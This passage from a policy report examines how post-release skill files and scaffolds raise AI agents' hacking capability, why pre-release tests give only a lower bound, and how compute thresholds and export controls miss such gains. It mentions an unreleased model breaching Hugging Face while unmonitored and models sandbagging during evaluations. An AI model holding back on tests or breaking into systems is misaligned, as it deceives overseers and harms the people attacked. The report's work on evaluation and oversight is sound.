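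The campaign is good evidence that a scaffold can turn a public coding agent into a working part of an espionage operation. Nobody ran the same operation without the scaffold, so we can't measure how much it contributed. The campaign is also not evidence about skill files, because Anthropic detected the activity in September 2025, a month before it launched skills.

### Biology

None of the fixed-model experiments above covers biology, and there seems to be no published test of whether a skill file makes an agent better at dangerous biological work. The closest evidence is from SkillsBench, where skill files produced a large gain on natural science tasks. These tasks are harmless computer work, such as analysing data. The gain shows that written expertise can help with scientific work in general, but an agent that analyses data well may still be unable to help plan or carry out a difficult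 laboratory procedure.

The cybersecurity results don't transfer easily to biology, where feedback is slower. Wei and colleagues' agent could fail, revise its prompt and try again within minutes, while a laboratory experiment can take days and may fail for reasons the agent never observes. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. An attacker would therefore find it harder to use automated trial and error to improve instructions for biology than for cybersecurity.

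Instructions from an expert might matter more in biology than in cybersecurity. If Chacko and colleagues are right that quick feedback can replace a skill, skills should be most valuable where feedback is slow or missing, as it can be in biology. They point to the large healthcare gain in the first version of SkillsBench, although it came from only two tasks. Nobody has tested the idea on biological work that could cause serious harm.

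Human uplift studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't, so they don't measure how much a skill file adds to a model. Their results also depend on whether the participants ask good questions, understand the answers and can handle the equipment. Novices might gain nothing from a chatbot even if an expert's protocol would help an agent, or gain a lot even if a skill file adds nothing to the model. Measuring a protocol's effect would take a paired test, in which an agent plans harmless stand-in experiments with and without the protocol, and specialists mark the plans without knowing which ones used it.

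## How can a model be tested before its best instructions have been written?

Nobody can test a model with instructions that don't exist yet, so a pre-release test shows only that the model is at least as capable as its score suggests. Developers can partly make up for this by writing the best instructions they can, leaving a margin for later improvements and testing again after release. The main company frameworks call for some of this, but few of their current commitments include numbers.

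### Why a test gives a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It includes choosing a scaffold, writing instructions and deciding how long the model may work. Call the set of instructions the testers try T, and the set that anyone will have written by some later date L. Because L includes everything in T,

best score with T ≤ best score with L

The weights stay the same, but L grows whenever someone writes a new skill. On a fixed test, the right-hand side can therefore rise but not fall.

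Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a set of hacking tasks. Its developer adds stronger safeguards only to models that score above 50, so it releases this one without them. Three months later, somebody publishes a skill that raises the model's score by 16 points. Anyone who installs the skill has an agent that scores 56, while the developer's safety report still lists 40.

Sixteen points is roughly the average gain on SkillsBench, where the tasks are harmless and the comparison is with no skill. If the testers had already written good instructions, the model's score of 40 would include part of that gain, and a new skill would add less. Agents that had to search a large collection for skills gained less than 5 points, which would leave this model at about 45. But the alarm level exists because of people determined to do harm, who can choose a skill by hand.

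The inequality applies to true scores. A measured score can be too high by chance or because the answers leaked into the training data. A score is also only a proxy for danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a high score on an automated test indicates that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The company's safety group can then ask for deeper testing. A score of 56 would call for such testing.

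### Gains that come after training

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argued in June 2026 that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient" as more capability comes from outside the model. They describe three sources of this added capability.

Inference gain comes from letting a model do more computation when it runs. For example, a method called recursive self-aggregation raised a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to the level of o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or specialised military hardware.

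Most skills produce a systems gain. But if a government laboratory wrote its unpublished methods into a skill, the improvement would be an asset gain, and the model's developer could not have reproduced it in testing, however much it spent. Different sources of gain can also combine. An agent that searches for software flaws might use a skill to decide what to look for and a large token budget to check thousands of files.

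Systems gains are a particular problem for testers because many people can produce them. A developer has a few weeks and a limited staff to find the best set-up for a new model, while outsiders can keep looking for as long as the model is in use. Goemans and colleagues add that better models make the problem worse, since a complex scaffold with many tools can help a model more if the model is able to use it. They expect simple additions to matter less as models improve. The SkillsBench results fit this expectation better than the claim about complex scaffolds, since the strongest models gained less from skills than mid-range models did, but the benchmark did not test complex multi-agent systems.

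One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if the maximum capability doesn't rise, cheap improvements let ordinary users do more, so more people can do something dangerous. They want to supplement model testing with other kinds of oversight.

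The evidence on exploit writing suggests that the objection is right about the ceiling, but a ceiling doesn't make the pre-release test reliable. In the example, even if the base model limited every possible scaffold to a score of 70, the alarm level of 50 would still lie between the score the testers measured and the score someone else could reach.

### What current rules and frameworks require

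The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start a year later.

Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation requirement in the Code's safety chapter as "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that match both what potential misusers could do and how people will use the model. Its examples include scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering, fine-tuning and changes to how much computation the model may use. Because the standard rises as techniques improve, a developer that tested a new model in late 2026 without any skills would have trouble calling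 its methods state of the art.

The chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", so the duty to test continues after release. But the chapter covers only providers of models that pose systemic risk, not makers of AI systems, so someone who publishes a powerful skill has no testing duty under it.

OpenAI has the clearest wording on scaffolds. Under its Preparedness Framework, it tests with "the best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model. It regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed", which leaves the timing to the company. Its list of events that call for new testing includes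 new frontier models, much more capable agents and significant changes to how it offers an existing model, but not the publication of a skill by somebody else.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, repeats the lower-bound wording and adds "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size. As an example, it says that OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold when the company could not rule out that it was.

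OpenAI followed that approach with its Astra model in 2026. In August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels, and in September, after more evaluations, it confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model can discover and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so better tools or instructions could push a model over it without new training.

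The same summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had not been running its monitoring system on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Nobody has linked the breach to a skill file, but it is a reason to doubt that a developer's first estimate of a model's capabilities is close to the most the model can do.

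Anthropic's 2023 policy was more exact. It mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a 6-fold buffer, meaning that a model should be far enough below a danger level to remain below it after a 6-fold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company replaced these rules with a duty to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and make informal estimates of future gains. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer.

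The company's review of its first year under the policy supports that explanation. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the 6-fold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from these gaps to be low.

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no specific rule on scaffolds or elicitation. Anthropic instead promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public. Older models are therefore reviewed again regularly, although the policy does not require Anthropic to rerun old tests with new techniques. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, but not if a new skill makes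 an existing model more capable.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed testing intervals. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company aimed to test its models after every 6-fold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Early-warning tests would provide "an adequate safety buffer". In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", with an alert threshold to flag models that may be near a danger level.

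The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is 3.1, from April 2026. In a post since updated for that version, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it still relies on early-warning tests and applies safeguards before a model reaches a danger level. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update but criticises the framework's continued reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

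### Possible repairs and their weaknesses

One solution is to ask a question that testers can answer. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what "an actor with given resources" could get out of a model in a given time, since the absolute maximum is so hard to find. Wei and colleagues, for example, gave their imagined attacker eight hours on one H100 chip. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons similarly describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

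Skills complicate resource limits because they let an attacker use other people's work. A test might assume a novice with $100 and a weekend. If an expert then spends six months writing a skill and posts it online, the novice can use it for free. A resource limit therefore has to include an assumption about what will be free by the time of the attack, which is as uncertain as the maximum that the limit was meant to avoid estimating.

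A safety margin deals with this more directly. In the example, a developer that expects later skills to add 16 points could set the trigger for stronger safeguards at 34 instead of 50, and the model that scored 40 would get them. But 16 is an average, and in one SkillsBench domain the gain was nearly 29 points. A margin that wide would lower the trigger to about 21, and many models that pose little danger would then get the stronger safeguards too.

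Margins expressed in compute have the same weakness. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, a 6-fold buffer is worth 15 × log₁₀ 6, or about 12 points, and a skill that adds 16 points would use it up. Some of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied would also use it up.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it assumes the model has, which requires no numerical estimate. This practice becomes less useful as models approach the threshold, because testers can then rule out very little. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

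Developers can correct a margin that was too small by testing again after release. The schedule is a compromise between thoroughness and speed. Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six in 2024 because it found that frequent deadlines led to rushed elicitation, but a useful skill can spread around the world within days. Developers could respond faster by also retesting whenever an important technique appears, but somebody would have to decide which of the many new skills are important, and a company may not want to find that a model it already sells exceeds the threshold.

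A late test result is still useful for a hosted model, since the provider can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers who plan to release weights therefore need a wider safety margin from the start.

Developers have to spot new techniques early to know when to retest. Goemans and colleagues suggest that they watch GitHub, social media, research papers and the leaderboards of agent benchmarks such as SWE-Bench and Cybench, and share information about threats. A sudden jump on a leaderboard by a model that hasn't changed would be a good warning sign. But there are far too many published skills to test one by one, and most leaderboards measure ordinary work. An attacker with an effective hacking skill also has good reason to keep it private, so watching public sources will mostly catch techniques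 whose authors meant no harm, though these may be most of the techniques that exist.

Ideally, a developer could use forecasts to decide how large the margin should be. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for inference gains, which tend to follow regular curves. The UK AI Security Institute found this pattern when it raised token budgets in hacking tests. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, because a skill can supply the one missing step in a task and produce a jump that no earlier trend would have predicted.

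Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly enhancements add to a model's compute-equivalent gain over time. They called their results very rough and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They did not know how well different enhancements combine, and they had to rely on an ill-defined "average task". They recommended running experiments directly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

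### A practical test protocol

A developer could run that kind of experiment before release by testing one model under four conditions:

| Condition | Source of the instructions | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | The scaffold's standard instructions | The model's starting point |
| Best public skills | Testers search registries and choose by hand | What a determined user can do today |
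| Expert-written skills | Specialists who know the kind of task but have not seen the test | What a knowledgeable person could soon publish |
| Automatically optimised skills | A program revises the best skill after practice runs | What someone with computing power but little expertise could reach |

The testers would first split the tasks into a practice set and a final set, so that neither the specialists nor the optimising program could tailor a skill to the final questions. They would use their best scaffold and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and tell the model to load the skill, as a determined attacker would.

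Every run would have the same token limit, which would count the tokens the agent spends reading the skill. The developer should repeat the comparison at a second, much larger limit, because the limit alone can change the result a great deal. It should also cap and publish the amount spent on optimising the skills before the final runs, which would otherwise be a hidden advantage.

Suppose the four scores are 40, 43, 51 and 55. The model is over the alarm level of 50, although it would have passed if only the first two conditions had been tested. The gap between 43 and 55 gives the developer a measured starting point for its safety margin. If the optimising program's record shows that the practice score stopped rising long before the money ran out, more of the same effort would probably add little. If the score was still rising at the end, 55 is a loose lower bound and the margin should be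 larger.

Small differences take many runs to confirm. With 2,400 independent runs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and those runs need to cover many different tasks. The UK institute paid an average of $10 per run with a budget of 50 million tokens. At that price, 2,400 runs for each of the four conditions would cost about $96,000. Picking the highest of several scores also favours skills that did well by chance, so the testers should run the winning skill again on tasks they have kept back.

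The protocol works best in cybersecurity. Feedback is slower in biology, so the test would depend much more on the specialists and less on the optimising program. A model might also hold back during the tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI's framework recommends finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

If the protocol works, it would also create a new hazard, because the testers would have some of the most effective attack instructions anyone has written for that model, in files small enough to email. The developer would have to protect these files about as carefully as the model's weights. It could reduce the danger by writing skills for harmless stand-in tasks wherever those are close enough to the real ones.

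## What do rules based on training compute miss?

Rules based on training compute miss any ability that an agent gains from text after training. The EU, California and New York all use training compute to single out the most powerful models, and writing a skill adds nothing to that total. The thresholds are still useful because they show which models deserve close attention before anyone can test them. But they become less reliable as text and better algorithms let models below the thresholds do more.

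### The thresholds in December 2026

Lawmakers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Who has duties | Can a skill or scaffold trigger them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Companies that supply such models in the EU | Not through the compute total, but access to tools can count when the Commission designates a model |
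| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Developers that train such models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers that train such models and offer them in New York | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Developers had to report to the federal government | No |

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models, such as evaluating them and reporting serious incidents, on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can be based anywhere in the world. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a provider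 can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward the total. Providers should include the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate private training data, including data they discard. They can leave out testing and, if they train on a stronger model's outputs, the compute that trained that model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

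*Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act, describes the compute total as covering methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". This excludes a skill that someone writes after release. It is less clear whether the total includes compute the developer uses to optimise a prompt before release, because the guidelines tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. In practice, the compute involved would be too small to matter.

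The European Commission can also designate an individual model below the compute threshold, after weighing criteria that include its autonomy and "the tools it has access to". This is the clearest way for a scaffold to matter under these laws, though the duties would fall on the model's provider, not on the person who built the scaffold. The Commission would also have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A public skill that helps every model would do little to change which ones are the most advanced. In a note on AI agents, the Commission called its regulatory thinking "only preliminary at this stage".

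California's threshold is ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" to the model. Even if a court treated a skill as a modification, it would add no training compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Smaller developers only have to publish a less demanding transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

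New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, before it had taken effect, to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based test for "large" developers with California's $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it exempts almost everyone who writes skills.

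President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order among the main threshold rules and names no federal rule that replaced it.

### The one-third rule for people who modify a model

Many companies take someone else's model and change it. The EU had to decide when such a company becomes a provider with duties of its own, and the AI Act doesn't say. The Commission's guidelines set the line at one third of the compute that trained the original model:

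modifier's threshold = original training compute / 3

For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, this is about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines include a formula for converting hardware use into FLOP:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, and the examples in the guidelines use 50% utilisation. At that rate, a company would have to run 1,000 H100s for about 78 days to reach the threshold.

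Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training data, so fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 17,000 times too little. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

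Writing a skill doesn't train the model, so it adds nothing to training compute. The rule therefore treats a skill that raises an agent's score by 1 point the same as one that raises it by 50 points.

A program that improves skills by trial and error uses computing power, but it would have trouble reaching the threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP even if the Commission decided to count this use. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a practice run of 50 million tokens on a model with 32 billion weights takes about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Reaching the threshold would take about a million such runs. GEPA, the prompt-improving program, needed only a few thousand attempts per test, on a much smaller model.

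Modifiers often can't find out how much compute trained the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for any model with systemic risk. When the figure is known, the threshold rises with it, so a company could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^26. The Commission scales the threshold this way because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

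New York seems to set an even higher threshold for people who modify models. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model. On that reading, someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model has no duties unless their own work uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

The one-third rule fits skills badly because the Commission's reasons for it apply to some skills that it misses. The Commission wants to catch modifications that significantly change a model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and it argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what a large modification will do. Nor can the provider reasonably foresee what a skill will do if a stranger publishes it a year after the model's release. Training compute is a reasonable sign of a significant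 change when the change comes from training, but it doesn't measure changes that come from text.

It would still be odd to treat every author of a good skill as a model provider. A provider must document the training data and have a copyright policy for it, which makes no sense for a two-page text file. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its original provider must also assess risks throughout the model's life, so that provider is already responsible for considering what new skills might do. Below that threshold, nobody has that duty unless the Commission has designated the model.

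### The criticisms

Critics had other objections to compute thresholds before skills existed. Ansari summarises two of the main ones. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore gains made when a model runs. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold:

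- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding a trained model into a larger one
- letting a model do far more computation for each answer

The Commission's guidelines partly close the middle two routes. A provider that builds on existing weights must add the compute used to train them to its own total. Fine-tuning someone else's model remains largely open because of the one-third rule, and using extra computation at answer time remains completely open. Ansari's table of threshold rules lists every rule as "Silent" on the treatment of inference.

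Ansari suggests that an ability normally requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model thinks for longer or makes many attempts. That hundredfold saving is illustrative, not measured. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models was about tenfold.

Skills are a fifth route, and in one respect they are harder for regulators to deal with. A developer that uses one of the other four has decided to build a stronger system, and a regulator can at least identify that developer. With skills, strangers can later improve a modest model that its developer trained in good faith. Suppose a model took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a quarter of the EU threshold, and someone writes a skill with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task. On that task, the agent performs like a model without the skill that was trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act would presume that such a model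 poses systemic risk, but the legal total for the model actually in use is still 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That comparison is limited because the threshold is meant to pick out models that are good at many things, and the skill has improved only one. A skill for analysing spreadsheets doesn't make a model dangerous. The comparison matters when the task is something like finding software flaws.

Another problem is that extra compute buys less as models grow. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, after training with compute C:

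loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Increasing training compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.087. Increasing it from 10^25 to 10^26 takes 100 times as much additional compute but lowers the loss by 0.043, about half as much. If these figures are right, models on either side of a high threshold will become harder to tell apart by what they can do.

The evidence for that is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range had moved closer to the best models on a test of broad knowledge, but among models of a fixed size, the gap was steady or growing. They also say that their formula may not describe models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves, and most of the strongest models are now trained in these ways.

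### The defence: a cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly don't claim that compute measures danger. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and uses it because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%.

The strongest argument for the filter is that it gives early notice. A company has to plan a large training run in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the total before the run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will pass the threshold. A capability test can't give notice this early because there is no model to test yet.

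Compute is also hard to dispute. A company can contest whether its model is good at hacking, and test results depend on the scaffold and the token budget, but a training run uses a definite number of operations. The law can then correct wrong classifications separately. A provider whose model passes the EU threshold may present evidence that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The guidelines advise providers to include the model's expected use of tools in that evidence, so a company can't easily make its case by describing only the model without tools.

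Ansari partly accepts this defence, calling thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that can't be the whole regime. *Beyond Training* surveys the debate and finds much the same view among people who are more supportive of thresholds. One group wants regulators to combine thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release. Another has worked out in detail how to measure cumulative compute under the AI Act, but it limits its proposal to training and treats enforcement at the point of use as an open problem.

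### Do skills defeat the filter?

A training compute threshold still works as a filter for models above it, even if skills make them more capable, because it brings them to a regulator's attention. The next question is whether the providers' tests account for what these models could do with better instructions.

Rules based on training compute miss agents built on models below the threshold. The hacking agent that Wei and colleagues cheaply improved used a model with 32 billion weights. A developer would have to train a model of that size on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest amount in any of the Commission's examples is 36 trillion tokens, so the agent's model was almost certainly under the threshold.

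How much these misses matter depends on the ability. A compute threshold is a poor way to identify who can find software flaws, because small models in a good scaffold can do it. It works better for exploit writing, where frontier models are far ahead. The most capable agents are still built on the most capable models, which a threshold identifies fairly well.

A more precise way to put the question is to ask how much margin a threshold has. Call the legal line T. Let D be the training compute at which a plain model becomes dangerous at some task, and let g be the compute-equivalent gain from the best available instructions. A model with those instructions becomes dangerous at D / g, so the filter catches every dangerous combination only if

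T ≤ D / g

For any serious risk, nobody knows D, the effective training compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If D were 10^26, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would allow for a gain of up to 10, while the American state laws would leave no margin. Some of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains well above 10. On these assumptions, the EU threshold would catch many enhanced models but not all.

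Better algorithms also shrink the margin, even without skills. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that they double the value of a given amount of compute about every eight months. In the example, a skill with a gain of 5 lowers the danger point to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, and eight months of better algorithms would lower it to the threshold itself. At that rate, such a skill has the same effect as about a year and a half of progress in algorithms, so skills speed up a decline that lawmakers would have had to deal with anyway.

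Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but most of the political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By the following spring, tens of models were about to pass 10^25, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

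If the threshold stays where it is, the Commission will have to supervise dozens of models that are no longer near the frontier, but raising it tenfold would remove the margin for better instructions in the example. Keeping the threshold low and reducing the duties for models that are clearly behind the frontier would avoid some of this conflict. The existing right to contest a classification already works a little like this.

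Skills do mean that regulators can't safely ignore every model below the compute threshold. California's legislature accepts in its SB 53 findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The EU's power to designate individual models is a better answer because it needs no new law. But the Commission would first have to learn that a particular combination of model and instructions is dangerous, and if the model has open weights, copies will already be in circulation by then.

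Lawmakers would ruin the filter if they added the effect of instructions to the compute total. A skill has no single compute-equivalent gain for a developer to add, and the developer would also have to report, before training, how useful other people's future instructions will be. The filter is useful because it is simple, so it makes more sense to leave it alone and add separate checks for what happens after release.

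### What chip export controls still limit

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. The controls are meant to limit how large a model a country can train and how much it can run its models. They can't stop a skill from crossing a border, and someone who already has a model and enough hardware to run it, which for a small model can be a home computer, can use the skill without buying another chip.

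But an agent needs hardware every time it runs, whatever its instructions. The practice run of 50 million tokens described earlier would keep one H100 busy for about 1.8 hours at 50% utilisation. Chips usually run less efficiently than that when generating text, so this is close to a minimum. One person with one rented chip could do several runs a day. An organisation would need about 2,500 H100s to do a million runs in a month.

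Chip controls do little against a single attacker with a good skill, but they can still limit an operation that depends on running agents in huge numbers. Some scaffolds, such as LATS, can make chips more valuable because they improve results by using far more computation per answer. Other skills save computation by cutting out wasted steps, so a country short of chips has an extra reason to write good ones.

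This limit weakens with time too. Gundlach and colleagues use a conservative estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of nine each year. If all of that drop came from needing fewer chips, the job that takes 2,500 H100s today would take about 280 a year from now. Controls on training may hold up better, because a country that can't train or obtain a frontier model has to use its skills with a weaker one. That advantage lasts only while the country can't get the strongest models' weights, and it ends if a developer publishes them.

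## What can controls on weights and model access still achieve?

Controls on weights and access can still keep the strongest models away from attackers, even when anyone can download instructions that would make those models more dangerous. They achieve much less once a freely available model is good enough for the attack. In an extreme use of access control, the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of what one of them had produced in response to a prompt.

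### Why weights are easier to guard than skills

A skill of 5,000 tokens takes up roughly 20 kilobytes. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, about three million times as much, and frontier models are probably much larger. That much data is harder to smuggle out of a company's servers than a text file.

The difficulty of making weights matters more than their size. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains why. Rivals can often obtain or work out a model's design and supporting code, but these produce meaningless output without trained weights. Training the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Few organisations can do that, so a government has only a few places to protect, whereas it would have to watch almost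 everyone to control who writes skills.

Weights lose this advantage once somebody steals them, because a thief can copy them as freely as a skill. The bureau warned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. A thief can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where its developer can't see the prompts. Weight security therefore protects a company's other controls too, since screening users and suspending accounts have no effect on a stolen copy.

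A skill does nothing without a model, and even an expert's skill may do little for a weak one. Keeping a strong model out of an attacker's hands can therefore prevent them from using a skill effectively, even if the skill can no longer be recalled, as long as they have no good substitute for the model. But weight security doesn't stop an ordinary customer from asking a hosted model to write down its methods for use with a different model.

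### The export rule for closed weights

The bureau's rule, published in January 2025, would have required a licence to export closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For most of the world, officials would have refused applications by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner destinations, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could have received weights without a licence if they met security requirements. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

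The rule placed no new restrictions on apps and programming interfaces, so people abroad could still have used the models through them. The bureau saw this as a strength, because foreign customers would get the benefits of a model while its weights stayed somewhere secure. But the rule would have done nothing about a foreign user who gave a hosted model a harmful skill, so dealing with that would have remained the provider's job.

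The bureau exempted all open-weight models. It judged that their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed their risks for now, and it knew of none above the compute threshold. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download.

That second exemption makes sense because an open-weight model can substitute for an equally capable closed one, but the bureau planned to compare models by their average scores on common benchmarks. An open-weight model could match a closed one on average and still be much worse at writing exploits. The rule would then have stopped protecting closed weights that an attacker still had good reason to steal.

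The rule was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It formally ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule focuses on chips and on the computing power that overseas data centres rent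 to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have given the public that ability.

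Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

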